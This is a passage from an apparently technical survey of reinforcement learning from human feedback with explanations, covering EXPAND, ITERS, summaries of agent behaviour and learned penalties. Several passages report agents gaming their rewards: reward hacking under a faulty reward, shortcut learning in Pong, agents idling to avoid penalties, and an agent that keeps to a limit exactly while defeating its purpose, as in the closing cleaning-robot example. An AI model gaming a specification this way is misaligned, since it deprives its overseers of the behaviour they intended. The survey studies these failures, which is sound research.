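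Guan and colleagues also tried using the trainer's boxes without augmentation. In their Attention-Align method, a layer of the network shows which parts of the image the network is using, and an extra loss compares this map with the boxes pixel by pixel. This approach had worked in supervised learning but failed here, which they attributed to deep reinforcement learning being less stable. EXPAND also outperformed Ex-AGIL, in which a separate network learns to predict the boxes and the agent sees an image masked using those predictions.

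Another likely reason is that alignment is stricter than the trainer intended. A box is a rough outline, but the loss treats every pixel in it as equally important, including the empty background around the ball. EXPAND requires only that the pixels outside the boxes make no difference, so the network can rely on whichever pixels inside them are useful.

In an ablation, the researchers removed one part of the method at a time and found that each use of the blurred copies sped up learning in Pixel-Taxi and Pong. Applying the trainer's judgment to the copies helped without the invariance loss, the invariance loss helped without the copied judgments, and combining them worked best. According to an earlier version of the paper, all the variants eventually reached near-optimal play, including the one that ignored the boxes, so in these two tasks the explanations affected how fast the agent learned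 but not how well it could eventually play.

### The test with human trainers

Three graduate students trained agents in the human test, in three runs of at most 30 minutes each. They gave 2,026 labels with explanations and 2,405 without, a difference of only about 16 percent. They could give more than one explained label per second in large part because a detection and tracking program highlighted likely objects and followed them from frame to frame, so they often only had to deselect the irrelevant ones.

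This is reasonable evidence that people can supply explanations with little effort when the software can find the objects for them. It is much weaker evidence of how well agents learn from people. Karalus and Lindner (2021) warn in *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* that chance can easily mislead when an evaluation includes only a few people. Even if explanations made no difference, three runs with them would all beat three runs without them one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three runs out of six. The amount of feedback also differs greatly from the simulations. At the students' pace, the 30,000 labels that the simulated user gave in Pixel-Taxi would take more than seven hours.

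An earlier version of the paper reports a larger human experiment, with about 10,000 labels and an hour of a trainer's time over 100,000 steps. EXPAND scored over 30 percent higher than DQN-TAMER in Enduro and Asterix and solved the first room of Montezuma's Revenge 15 times on average, twice as often as DQN-TAMER. But the two methods differ in how they use the labels as well as in whether they use boxes. The final version added a fairer comparison, with an agent that had the same advantage loss but no boxes, and EXPAND no longer led in Montezuma's Revenge. That comparison used simulated feedback, so the experiments aren't strictly comparable, but much of the earlier lead in that game probably came from the advantage loss.

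### When the boxes include the wrong thing

Guan and colleagues tested what their Pong agents relied on by blurring small areas of the screen one at a time and measuring how much the policy changed. By 20,000 steps, the policy changed most when they blurred the ball or the opponent's paddle, both of which the simulated user had boxed. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the invariance loss trains the network to give the same Q-values when the rest of the screen is blurred. A blurring test should therefore find little effect there whenever training has worked.

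A box around the opponent's paddle may be a mistake. The computer opponent in Pong always follows the ball, so an agent can position its paddle by watching the opponent's instead of the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that deep agents learn this shortcut. They trained agents that scored well and whose importance maps looked sensible. When they made the opponent invisible while it went on playing, the agents could no longer even catch the ball. They could fix the problem in a different kind of agent, which chooses actions based on a readable list of objects and distances, by removing the opponent's position from the list.

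Their deep agents used a different learning algorithm and no human feedback, so the result doesn't show that EXPAND agents take the same shortcut. But EXPAND wouldn't prevent it if the trainer boxed both paddles, because the copies leave everything inside the boxes sharp. A trainer might well box both, since the opponent matters to the game. Delfosse and colleagues point out that an importance map shows which parts of an image a model uses but not why, and a trainer's boxes have the same limitation. A box around the opponent doesn't show whether the agent should aim away from that paddle or copy its movements.

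### Other ways to give a reason

Karalus and Lindner let the trainer explain a "bad" label by naming either a better action for the same state or a state in which the action would have been right. Either explanation gives TAMER a second, positive example. An additional loss pushes the network's internal representations of the two examples apart to make the difference between them easier to learn.

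With simulated users, both kinds of answer sped up learning in two control tasks and a grid task, mainly early in training. Unlike EXPAND, the method doesn't need images, and naming a better action gives the agent an alternative, which a "bad" label doesn't. But the trainer has to know the right action, while someone drawing boxes only has to know what it depends on. Each named action also yields only one extra example, compared with five for an explanation in EXPAND.

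Most later work on protecting the important parts of an image no longer uses the trainer's boxes. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains agents to attend to the same task-relevant regions before and after the rest of the image changes, using maps computed from the agent's own network. In imitation learning, where a robot learns from demonstrations, *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) gets the maps from a vision-language model, which processes both images and text.

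Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation*, also worked on imitation learning and found a drawback in leaving the important regions untouched. They replaced the unimportant areas of training images with unrelated pictures. When the background changed, the success rate of robots trained this way was 55 percentage points lower than the standard method's in familiar scenes. The shortfall was only 13 points when they blended at least 20 percent of another picture into every pixel, even the most important. EXPAND never alters the inside of a box, so its agents might have a similar weakness.

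Automatic maps save human effort, but they contain no information about what a person wants. If a policy has mistakenly learned to follow the opponent's paddle, a map of what the policy relies on will mark that paddle as important, and the augmentation will preserve the mistake. A trainer who knows the agent shouldn't follow the paddle can leave it out of the boxes.

In EXPAND, a person cannot use a box to object to something that happens over time, such as a car's repeated changes of speed, because each state covers only four consecutive frames. Gajcin and colleagues adopted EXPAND's principle of varying whatever the explanation leaves out and applied it to whole stretches of behaviour.

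## The ITERS training loop and what the person is shown

Unlike the earlier methods, ITERS (Iterative Reward Shaping) lets the person judge whole stretches of behaviour and contradict the environment's reward. Gajcin and colleagues developed it at IBM Research and Trinity College Dublin and presented it at the 2023 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI). They intended it for developers looking for a suitable reward function and for users who want an agent to suit their own preferences.

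In active inverse reward design, an earlier method for correcting a faulty reward, the person repeatedly chooses between two reward functions. Gajcin and colleagues object that this works only if the person already knows all the parts of the reward and how they affect the agent. A developer who never thought of lane changes would not include a penalty for them among the choices, but could still notice that a car keeps changing lanes.

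### Marks, labels and scores

*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) had already replaced feedback on single actions with one number per episode, the sum of all its rewards. Its algorithm estimates the reward for each action from these totals. If two steps forward and one turn score −3, and one step forward and two turns also score −3, then a step and a turn must each have a reward of −1. With many noisy totals, the algorithm estimates the rewards that fit them best. Gajcin and colleagues consider it hard for non-experts to supply these totals. In ITERS, the person only has to mark where the unwanted behaviour starts and ends.

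A simpler option is to label each whole episode "good" or "bad". Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, showed that an agent can learn from such labels. However, a single label for a long episode can contain very little information. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, assume that the person approves of a segment with probability

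1 / (1 + exp(−x)),

where x is the sum of its rewards. Take one 20-step episode worth 10 and another worth 8. The person approves of both more than 99.9 percent of the time, so the labels hardly distinguish them. Now cut each episode into four segments, and suppose that the whole difference lies in one of them, which is worth 2.5 in the better episode and 0.5 in the worse one. The person approves of the better segment 92 percent of the time and of the worse one only 62 percent.

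Du and colleagues proved that the reward an agent loses while learning from such labels depends on the factor exp(H r_max / 2m), where H is the number of steps in an episode, r_max is the largest possible reward per step and m is the number of segments. For 20 steps and an r_max of 1, the factor is about 22,000 for whole episodes and 12 for episodes split into four segments. If the person gives scores instead of labels, the number of segments hardly matters.

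This supports asking people to judge short stretches, but it provides less evidence about letting them choose where the stretches begin and end. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, found that choosing the cuts adaptively brings almost no gain over equal segments. In their analysis, however, an algorithm makes the cuts without knowing what the person dislikes, whereas in ITERS the person can put the boundaries around the fault. Both analyses also assume that a judgment depends on a sum of rewards for single steps. As with the car that keeps changing speed, such a sum can't represent an objection to frequent lane changes unless the state records earlier ones.

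### The loop

One round of ITERS has five steps:

1. The agent trains for k time steps. In the first round, it trains on the written reward alone.
2. The software runs the partly trained policy and shows the person a summary, the m trajectories that earned the most under the current reward.
3. The person marks any unwanted stretch and can add an explanation.
4. The software makes many artificial variants of each marked stretch and uses them to update the reward-shaping model, a network that predicts how strongly the person would object to a new segment.
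5. The same agent resumes training, with the model's prediction acting as a penalty on top of the written reward.

The rounds continue until the person is satisfied or the software reaches a maximum number of rounds, n. Gajcin and colleagues used DQN agents in three tasks: the 5×5 grid, driving on a four-lane highway and ordering stock for a shop. They set m to 10 in all three. Their other settings give the following totals for a full run:

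| Task | Steps per round (k) | Rounds (n) | Training steps in total | Trajectories to watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 20,000 | 50 | 1,000,000 | 500 |
| Highway | 10,000 | 50 | 500,000 | 500 |
| Stock ordering | 10,000 | 30 | 300,000 | 300 |

A person who marks very little still has to watch several hundred episodes unless they stop early, so the number of marks understates their effort.

### Showing the trajectories with the highest reward

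A partly trained agent still behaves somewhat randomly, so Gajcin and colleagues select trajectories that score well under the current reward. This is a sensible way to look for reward hacking, because trajectories that exploit a faulty reward should rank near the top by that reward.

Suppose the software runs the policy 100 times and two of the runs contain a fault. Ten runs picked at random would have a 19 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the fault earns enough reward to put both runs among the ten best, a person shown those ten is certain to see both. The person can then object before further training makes the behaviour common.

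But if the fault lowers the reward, the person sees neither run. This does little harm when the written reward penalises the fault heavily enough, since training will tend to remove it, but it matters more when the penalty is too small. Suppose a fast car earns 100 per episode, or 40 if it crashes, which happens in one episode out of 20. A careful car always earns 90. The fast car averages 97, so training favours driving fast. The ten best episodes are all free of crashes, so the person will object only if the speed itself looks dangerous.

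Luck also affects the ranking. Customer demand in the stock-ordering task is random, so some runs score well because demand happened to suit the agent's orders. The more runs the software chooses from, the less typical the ten best become. Gajcin and colleagues list the number of trajectories shown among their settings, but not the number of runs they were chosen from.

From the second round on, the current reward includes the penalty, so marked behaviour can disappear from the summary while the agent still does it. Suppose the grid agent still spins in 80 of 100 runs and walks to the goal in the other 20, and the penalty is now large enough that walking earns a higher reward than spinning. All ten trajectories in the summary then show the agent reaching the goal. A person who takes them as typical would stop training, even though the agent still fails in most runs.

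### Choosing moments by what is at stake

Instead of ranking whole episodes, the software could look for the moments at which the agent's choice matters most. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, measure the importance of a state by the gap between its best and worst Q-values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a).

Here are two moments on a highway, with invented values:

| Situation | Stay in lane | Change lane | Brake | Accelerate | Importance |
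|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 8.9 | 9.0 | 8.7 | 8.9 | 0.3 |
| Slow car just ahead | 3.0 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 2.1 | 6.5 |

The agent's choice of action hardly matters on the empty road. Behind the slow car, the wrong action is 6.5 worse than the right one, so HIGHLIGHTS would show that moment. As the agent runs in simulation, the algorithm keeps a short list of the most important states, each with the states just before and after it for context. In the experiments, each summary had five clips of 40 states. Because the most important states can look alike, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state only with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two.

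Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three agents that had trained on Ms. Pac-Man for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, with a bonus for picking the better player. With HIGHLIGHTS, the odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high as with random clips and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than HIGHLIGHTS on the hardest pair, the two weaker agents.

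The participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the first experiment, they compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 episodes more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people who watch a short summary do not realise what it leaves out.

These agents learned from the game's own score, which was also the standard for judging them. When the reward is faulty, the Q-values are wrong too. For example, a person may dislike frequent lane changes when the written reward has no penalty for them. On the empty road in the table, changing lane has a Q-value of 9.0 and staying has 8.9. The gap is small because the penalty is missing, so HIGHLIGHTS would miss the fault unless it occurred close to a more important moment. Ranking episodes by reward does not reliably find the fault either, since needless lane changes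 earn nothing extra, but they will appear in the ten best episodes if the agent makes them often.

The measure also depends on the agent's own Q-values. Amir and Amir warn that it may miss states that people consider important when the agent is weak, and ITERS shows people partly trained agents from the first round onward. A single absurd action that the agent would never take can also make a state look important. *I Don't Think So* (2021) uses a version that subtracts the second-best Q-value instead of the worst.

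Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, averaged the original gap over whole trajectories to find an agent's best behaviour. In LunarLander, where the agent must land a spacecraft, the five top-ranked runs all ran to the 1,000-step limit and scored 117 points on average. When the researchers also weighted each gap by how close the state's value was to the final state's, the top five scored 207 points and took 319 steps. The original gap did not find good landings, but a person looking for faults might learn more from the runs it ranked highest.

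### Mixing common and unusual moments

Gajcin and colleagues limited ITERS to tasks with episodes, because each trajectory in the summary is a complete episode. For tasks that never end, they suggest showing the most interesting parts of the agent's behaviour. They refer to Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, who look for several kinds of moment in the record of an agent's behaviour:

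- situations that the agent meets very often or very rarely
- situations in which its choice of action is nearly always the same or varies widely
- high and low points, where the state's value is at least as high, or at least as low, as that of every state that can follow
- the most likely path from a low point to a high point.

They measure how much the choice of action varies with

−Σ p ln p / ln N,

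where p is the share of each action and N is the number of actions. With four actions, the result is 1 if the agent takes each a quarter of the time. It is only 0.12 if the agent takes one action 97 percent of the time and each of the others 1 percent.

Sequeira and Gervasio tested eleven kinds of summary with the game Frogger, in which a frog must cross a road and then a river. They analysed the answers of 77 people, who watched clips of three agents and judged where each spent its time, where it needed practice and how good it was overall. No kind of summary worked for every agent and every question. Showing only favourable moments gave an incomplete picture of the agents' abilities, while showing only low points or rare situations could make all three seem equally bad. Mixing common and rare situations worked well overall. Summaries with one clip of every kind did not work well overall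 and left people the least confident.

One of the agents had a faulty reward. It lost 10,000 points for dying in the river but gained only 5,000 for reaching a lily pad on the far side, so it avoided the river completely and lost all its lives to cars or the move limit. Its main problem was that it would not jump onto the logs, but the summaries gave people the impression that it needed practice everywhere. The study's error scores exaggerate how wrong people were, because Sequeira and Gervasio used the number of deaths in each area as the correct answer. The agent never died in the river, so naming the river counted as a mistake. Even so, the participants did not single out the river, and a person who cannot locate a problem will have trouble explaining it to ITERS.

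For tasks without episodes, Gajcin and colleagues propose showing the agent's "most unusual learned behaviors". Showing common situations would probably be more useful for the faults they tested. An agent that spins on the spot or keeps changing lanes does so regularly, so a selection of rare moments could miss the problem.

Adding failures to a summary can also mislead the reviewer, at least when the reviewer is a language model. In *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization*, Abu Hara, Murarri and Zito (2026) had a model read records of a policy's runs and revise the policy. When they gave it the best, worst and median runs, it often treated the worst as typical, even if most runs had gone well. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task, this mistake explained 76.6 percent of the revisions that made the policy worse. Giving the model the median run and overall statistics, such as the failure rate,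 worked better.

People may not overreact in the same way, but statistics could help them too. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding figures on overall performance to the clips. In the fast car example, a person who saw a crash rate of 5 percent next to the ten best episodes would learn about the crashes those episodes leave out.

### Judging whether an update helped

ITERS stops when the person is satisfied, so its result depends on whether people can tell that an agent has improved. Gajcin and colleagues used a simulated user and a fixed number of rounds, so they did not test this. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) reports a controlled study of this question with 280 people, though not with ITERS.

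The participants watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid with patches of lava. They knew the scoring rules: 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, minus 2 for a red ball, 3 for entering lava and 0.1 for every step. They corrected any action they disagreed with, and the software picked a new policy from a small set of ready-trained ones, choosing the one that best matched all their corrections so far. There were five such rounds. The researchers warned everyone that an update could make the agent worse, and divided the participants at random into four groups:

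| Group | What people saw after an update | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A notice that the agent had changed | 69 |
| Same | Old and new policies on the board they had just corrected | 62 |
| Random | Old and new policies on a randomly chosen board | 76 |
| Contrast | Old and new policies on the board where their scores differed most | 73 |

The control group received every update automatically, while the others could accept or reject each one. In the control group, 74 percent of updates improved the agent on the board that the person had corrected, but only 65 percent improved its average over 18 boards, even though the people making the corrections knew the rules.

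People who saw the same board again judged the agent well on that board. But when an update lowered the average over all 18 boards, they rejected it only 42.0 percent of the time, compared with 72.7 percent in the contrast group. The contrast group also ended up with better agents, which scored 9.77 on average, against 9.02 in the random group and 8.11 in the control group.

Despite this difference, the same-board and contrast groups were almost equally satisfied with the demonstrations, with average ratings of 4.98 and 4.90. The same-board group gave higher ratings for how well the demonstrations showed the effect of their feedback. This is a problem for a loop that ends when the person is satisfied, because a demonstration can satisfy people and still lead them to accept a worse agent.

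ITERS shows the person only the current agent, whereas the contrast group also saw the previous one. It also has no step for rejecting an update. In these respects it resembles the control condition, which produced the weakest agents. The parallel is loose, because an ITERS user sees ten new trajectories each round and can mark any new fault, whereas the agents in the study came from a fixed set and did not learn from the corrections.

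It would be easy to add a comparison of the old and new agents to ITERS, but hard to choose the most informative comparison. Solomon and colleagues found the contrast board using the same scoring rules that defined a good agent. ITERS has no access to the true reward, and a search based on the current reward would favour differences already included in that faulty reward. *I Don't Think So* takes a more suitable approach, building summaries around states where two policies choose different actions. Software can find these states without a measure of which policy is better, so the person can make that judgment.

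## From a marked trajectory and its explanation to a penalty

Someone who has watched ten trajectories of the grid agent may have only one objection, such as that the agent turned four times in a row and ended up where it started. But the DQN needs a reward after each of the 20,000 steps it takes before the next summary. The reward-shaping neural network, R_s, extends that one objection to all those steps.

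### Marking a stretch of behaviour

Since R_s takes inputs of a fixed size, Gajcin and colleagues set the maximum length l of a marked stretch to 5 steps for the grid and the highway and 7 for stock ordering. The software clips longer stretches to l steps and pads shorter ones with randomly generated states and actions. It also gives the network the stretch's actual length, which is the only indication of how many steps are padding.

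If each item takes one number, a step in the grid consists of six numbers, five for the state and one for the action. Five steps and the recorded length make 31 inputs. When the person marks four turns, 24 of these inputs describe the turns, six are random, and the last is the length, 4.

Because l limits the length of a marked trajectory, somebody has to guess how long a fault lasts before anyone has seen it. A passenger who objects to ten changes of speed in a minute can't mark the whole minute if l covers only a few seconds. The experiments avoided this problem because Gajcin and colleagues knew the faults in advance. In the stock-ordering task, for instance, the simulated user complains about the number of orders per week, and l is seven days.

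### Three kinds of explanation

The person can add a reason for the mark in one of three forms:

- **A feature of the state.** If a car speeds up dangerously, the person selects the feature for speed.
- **An action.** If the car changes lanes too often, the person selects the steering action.
- **A rule.** The person writes a condition in a notation similar to SQL, a language for querying databases.

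For a passenger who dislikes frequent changes of speed, Gajcin and colleagues give the rule

COUNT[v(s_t) ≠ v(s_{t−1})] > c,

where v(s) is the car's speed in state s, and c is the largest number of changes the passenger will accept.

None of these is free text, so a passenger who feels carsick has to work out whether the speed or the steering is to blame, and then find the right feature or write a formula. The features also need names. This is easy in the three test tasks, where the state is a short list of quantities such as position, speed or stock. But if an agent plays from screen images, its features are thousands of pixels, and no single pixel represents speed.

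### Ten thousand variants of one mark

The explanation determines how the software augments the mark. For each marked stretch it makes p = 10,000 variants, which keep the important part and randomise the rest:

| Explanation | Same in every variant | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | The feature's value at each step | Everything else |
| Action | The sequence of actions | The states |
| Rule | The fact that the stretch meets the condition | Everything else |

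If the important part is continuous, the software adds noise to it with a standard deviation of 0.001, to allow for nearly identical stretches. The software never changes the recorded length. EXPAND, by comparison, makes only five copies of a state.

One mark covers much more behaviour with some explanations than with others. The simulated user in the highway task objects to more than two lane changes in five steps and gives the car's y coordinate, its position across the road, as the reason. If the car weaves between the two leftmost lanes in the marked trajectory, it does so in the same order in all 10,000 variants. But if each change moves the car by one lane, five successive positions on a four-lane road can form 90 sequences with more than two changes. The network may generalise from one sequence to another, but the variants don't help it do so. A rule such as COUNT[lane changed] > 2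 would cover all 90 sequences with a single mark.

The stock-ordering task does use a rule, COUNT(ACTION > 0) > 5, which a week meets if the agent places orders on six or seven days. Only eight sets of days meet the rule, the full week and the seven that leave out one day. The variants from one mark can easily include all eight, with many different order amounts.

### The buffer and the counts

The buffer B contains stretches of behaviour, and the list M records, for each stretch, the number of rounds in which the person has objected to similar behaviour. The network R_s is trained to take a stretch from B and predict its count in M. Gajcin and colleagues interpret this count as the strength of the person's dissatisfaction.

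Before the first round, they train a separate agent fully on the written reward, record its behaviour and put the recordings in the buffer with counts of 0. After each round, the software adds the new variants and updates the counts. It compares stretches by their important features only, so when the reason for a mark is the four turns, it treats turning in one corner of the grid and turning in another as the same behaviour. Suppose the person marks spinning in the first round and again in the second:

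| Contents of the buffer | Count at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings that don't match the marks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recordings that match the marks | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 10,000 variants from round 1 | – | 1 | 2 |
| 10,000 variants from round 2 | – | – | 2 |

The algorithm counts the rounds in which a behaviour is marked, so ten marks on the same behaviour in one round raise its count by only 1. It never lowers a count, so the person can't undo a mistaken mark.

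For a continuous feature, the comparison needs a tolerance, since two values with random noise are practically never equal. Gajcin and colleagues don't specify one. If the tolerance is too small, marking the same lane changes a second time adds new variants with a count of 1 instead of raising the old counts above 1, so the penalty doesn't grow.

The starting buffer is a questionable source of zeros. Its recordings come from an agent trained on the faulty reward, so they probably contain the behaviour the person will object to. In the grid, they contain little else, because that agent never steps forward. A later mark corrects the counts of the recordings that match it, but until then R_s is trained not to penalise the fault.

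Whether the spinning recordings match a mark depends on how the software cuts them. The recorded length is treated as important, and in the grid experiment the marks cover four steps while l is 5. If the recordings are five steps long, they don't match and keep their count of 0. The network could then distinguish marked from unmarked stretches by their recorded length, without using the actions. If the recordings do match, they get the same count as the variants, and no stretch in the buffer has a count of 0.

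Later rounds don't add examples of acceptable behaviour either, because the software stores only variants of marked stretches. It could also store the trajectories that the person watched and left unmarked, with counts of 0. But this would treat silence as approval, which Knox and Stone avoided in TAMER.

### From a count to a penalty

From the second round on, the agent trains on the reward

r_t = R_env(s_t, a_t) + λ R_s(the last l steps),

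where R_env is the written reward. Gajcin and colleagues print the formula with this plus sign, but it can't be right if R_s predicts the counts. Counts are never negative, so the agent would earn a bonus for whatever the person had marked. They describe the term as a penalty that grows with the number of marks, and for that it has to enter negatively:

r_t = R_env(s_t, a_t) − λ R_s(the last l steps).

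Each further round of marks raises the penalty by λ, until the behaviour disappears from the summaries and the person stops marking it. Nobody has to guess the right penalty in advance, as the developer did when setting it to 20 for a turn. A larger λ takes fewer rounds but can make the penalty too large, and the person can't lower it by marking less because counts never fall.

Someone still has to find a suitable scale, λ, for the penalty. A penalty of 0.1 matters in the grid, where each step gives a reward of −1, but it would be negligible if each step gave −100. Gajcin and colleagues chose λ by hand for each task, trying values from 0.01 to 2, and hope to adjust it automatically in future work.

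Unlike potential-based shaping, this penalty can change which policy is best, which is necessary for a correction. It also depends on earlier steps, which the DQN's state may not contain.

If λR_s is much larger than R_env, the agent is in effect training on the penalty alone, and it does best by choosing whatever behaviour R_s penalises least. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) tested this extreme with language-model agents. In every run with a penalty but no task reward, the success rate fell to zero, because doing nothing is the easiest way to avoid penalties. The same kind of penalty worked well alongside a task reward. On a benchmark of shell commands, it cut harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, while the rate of solved tasks stayed about the same. However, Li and Shi penalised behaviour that made no difference to whether the agent solved the task. The problem is harder for ITERS,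 because the written reward may favour the behaviour that the person wants to stop.

### A worked example in the grid

If the goal in the grid task is three cells straight ahead and an episode lasts at most 20 steps, walking to the goal gives an undiscounted return of −1 − 1 + 0 = −2, while turning 20 times gives 0.

Now let R_s predict the exact count for any four turns in a row and 0 for everything else. An agent that only turns completes such a run on its fourth step and on every step after that, 17 times in all. With λ = 0.1, the returns are:

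| Rounds in which the person has marked spinning | Turn 20 times | Walk to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | −1.7 | −2 |
| 2 | −3.4 | −2 |

After the first mark, spinning is still better than walking by 0.3, so the agent keeps spinning and the person marks it again. The second mark makes walking the better choice.

The same calculation shows what λ does. Gajcin and colleagues tried four values in the grid:

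| λ | Penalty for 20 turns, per marked round | Marked rounds until walking beats spinning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 12 |
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 3.4 | 1 |

This example is simplified. The distance to the goal and the 20-step limit are invented, and a neural network doesn't predict exact counts. The example uses windows of four steps, but l is 5 in the experiment. In the printed formula, R_s takes the steps from t − l to t, which would be six. A DQN also discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.9, walking returns −1.9, but each marked round lowers the return for spinning by only 0.61, because the first penalty comes on the fourth step and later ones count for less. Walking then beats spinning only after four marked rounds.

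The grid is also a poor test of whether R_s has learned the right thing. If the recordings match the marks, every stretch in the buffer can be a run of turns with the same count. A network that outputs this count for every input, including walking, then fits its training data perfectly. With λ = 0.1, every step gets an extra penalty of 0.1 after one marked round and 0.2 after two. Without discounting, walking returns −2.3 after one round and −2.6 after two, while spinning returns −2 and then −4. Walking again has the higher return after two marks, although the network has learned nothing about turning. Gajcin and colleagues suspect that with the largest λ in the grid, every action received a large penalty.

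### Trajectories that could not happen

While an agent turns on the spot, its coordinates and the goal's stay the same, and its direction changes by 90 degrees at each step. If the software draws each step's state independently, the agent and the goal both jump from cell to cell between turns in a variant. There are 25 × 24 × 4 = 2,400 states in which the agent is not yet at the goal. Given the first state of a four-turn stretch, each of the next three must be one particular state out of the 2,400. The chance that at least one of the 10,000 variants could really happen is then less than one in a million.

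This isn't necessarily harmful, because R_s doesn't choose the agent's actions and only has to be right about stretches that the agent can produce. Scrambling the states also helps, because it leaves the four turns as the only thing the variants share, so the network can't learn to link the objection to a particular cell.

The other half of the buffer contains only real recordings, while nearly all the marked examples are impossible. A network could tell the two apart by checking whether each position follows from the last, and it would then predict 0 for all real behaviour, including the fault. Matching discourages this shortcut by giving some real stretches higher counts. But few recordings may match in the highway task, where a recording has to agree with a mark in a continuous feature at every step.

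Guan and colleagues had been more careful in EXPAND. They chose blurring because it disturbs objects in an image without introducing new information. They warned against the common alternative of blacking out patches in tasks where small black blocks have a meaning. Pixel-Taxi is such a task, since its destination is a black cell. Random values carry the same risk. In the highway task, they can put another car in the same place as the agent's, so that a variant of frequent lane changes shows a crash instead. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* describes a compromise for sudoku puzzles, in which the software fills the irrelevant cells only with random numbers that are consistent with the example's label.

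Another option is to recombine pieces of real trajectories. CoDA, from *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (2020), swaps parts of two trajectories only where those parts don't influence each other. For example, if two balls roll across a table without touching, CoDA can combine the path of the first with another recorded path of the second, as long as the new pair doesn't collide.

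It is difficult to tell which parts are independent. In *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024) estimate how much the agent's action affects each object at a given moment and swap only the objects it hardly affects. They trained a simulated robot arm on recordings of kitchen tasks, then tested whether it could move the kettle when the other objects were in unfamiliar states. The arm succeeded in 81 percent of attempts, compared with 18 percent with CoDA and 7 percent without augmentation. CoDA had misidentified which objects were independent and produced impossible examples. In a second task, pushing blocks, such examples lowered performance, as did those from a method that changes parts of the state by a rule of thumb.

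These experiments used the artificial examples to train the policy, which must account for the consequences of actions. R_s is less sensitive to unrealistic examples. Still, realistic variants would be simple to generate in the grid, because turning changes neither the agent's position nor the goal's. The software could take both positions from another recorded trajectory, hold them constant for four steps and let only the direction change. Every variant would then be a sequence that the agent could produce. Gajcin and colleagues also name more realistic variants as a goal for future work.

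### Reasons that are too broad or wrong

Suppose a car steers left, accelerates, steers right, accelerates and steers left again. The person marks the stretch because of the lane changes and selects steering as the reason. But for an action-based explanation, the software keeps the whole sequence of actions constant, so the two accelerations appear in all 10,000 variants. R_s can then link the penalty to them as easily as to the steering.

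Experiments with image classifiers suggest that augmentation works poorly with this kind of imprecision. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) reports tests on two sets of images with a small decoy square added to each training image. The classifiers relied on the square, so they did badly on test images, where it no longer indicated the correct class. The researchers then compared several ways of using feedback that marked the square as irrelevant. A method that adds altered copies of the images, as CAIPI does, raised accuracy by 20 and 29.4 percentage points when the feedback covered the whole square, but by only 6.7 and 3.4 points when the feedback covered part of the square. The copies still contained the rest of the square, which the classifier could keep using. A method that directly penalises the network for relying on the marked area still gained 19.6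 and 24.2 points with partial feedback.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) also uses reasons without making copies, in this case for preference comparisons. A person might say that one trajectory is better because the robot picks up the large box. An extra term in the training loss ties the learned preference to that reason rather than to features that happened to occur with it. This made the learned rewards much less likely to depend on the wrong feature.

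A wrong reason probably does more damage in ITERS than in image classification. With the copying method, arbitrary feedback changed the classifiers' accuracy by about one point at most, since randomising a harmless part of an image has little effect. In ITERS, the reason also determines what the agent is penalised for. If the person objects to lane changes but selects speed, every variant keeps the speeds of the marked stretch and randomises the positions. The counts of all matching recordings also go up, including those in which the car stays in its lane. The car then learns to avoid certain speeds and keeps changing lanes. If the person marks the lane changes again for the same wrong reason, the penalty only grows.

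Rules can be too broad in ways that are hard to notice. The rule for frequent changes of speed counts every step at which the speed differs from that of the step before. Speed on the highway is a continuous value, so a drift of 0.01 km/h counts as a change. With c = 2, almost any five-step stretch of ordinary driving could break the rule, and so would almost any stretch with random speeds, which the software generates as variants. To avoid this, the passenger would have to specify a minimum difference, such as 2 km/h, and a non-programmer may not think of that.

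### Behaviour just short of a threshold

When the explanation is a rule, the software could check it directly on the last l steps and subtract a penalty whenever they break it. This would require no network or variants, and there would be no risk that R_s learns something other than the rule. Li and Shi take this approach, using a program that checks each action against fixed rules and attaches the penalty directly to the action that breaks them.

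However, an agent can obey an exact rule and still behave in a way the rule was meant to prevent. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects firsthand accounts of AI systems that did what their developers had asked for but not what they wanted. As an illustration, it describes a cleaning robot that could minimise visible clutter by hiding things in the wrong cabinets. An agent can exploit a threshold in the same way. If the limit is two lane changes in five steps, a car can make exactly two in every five steps for as long as it drives, and nobody who applies the rule will mark its trajectory.

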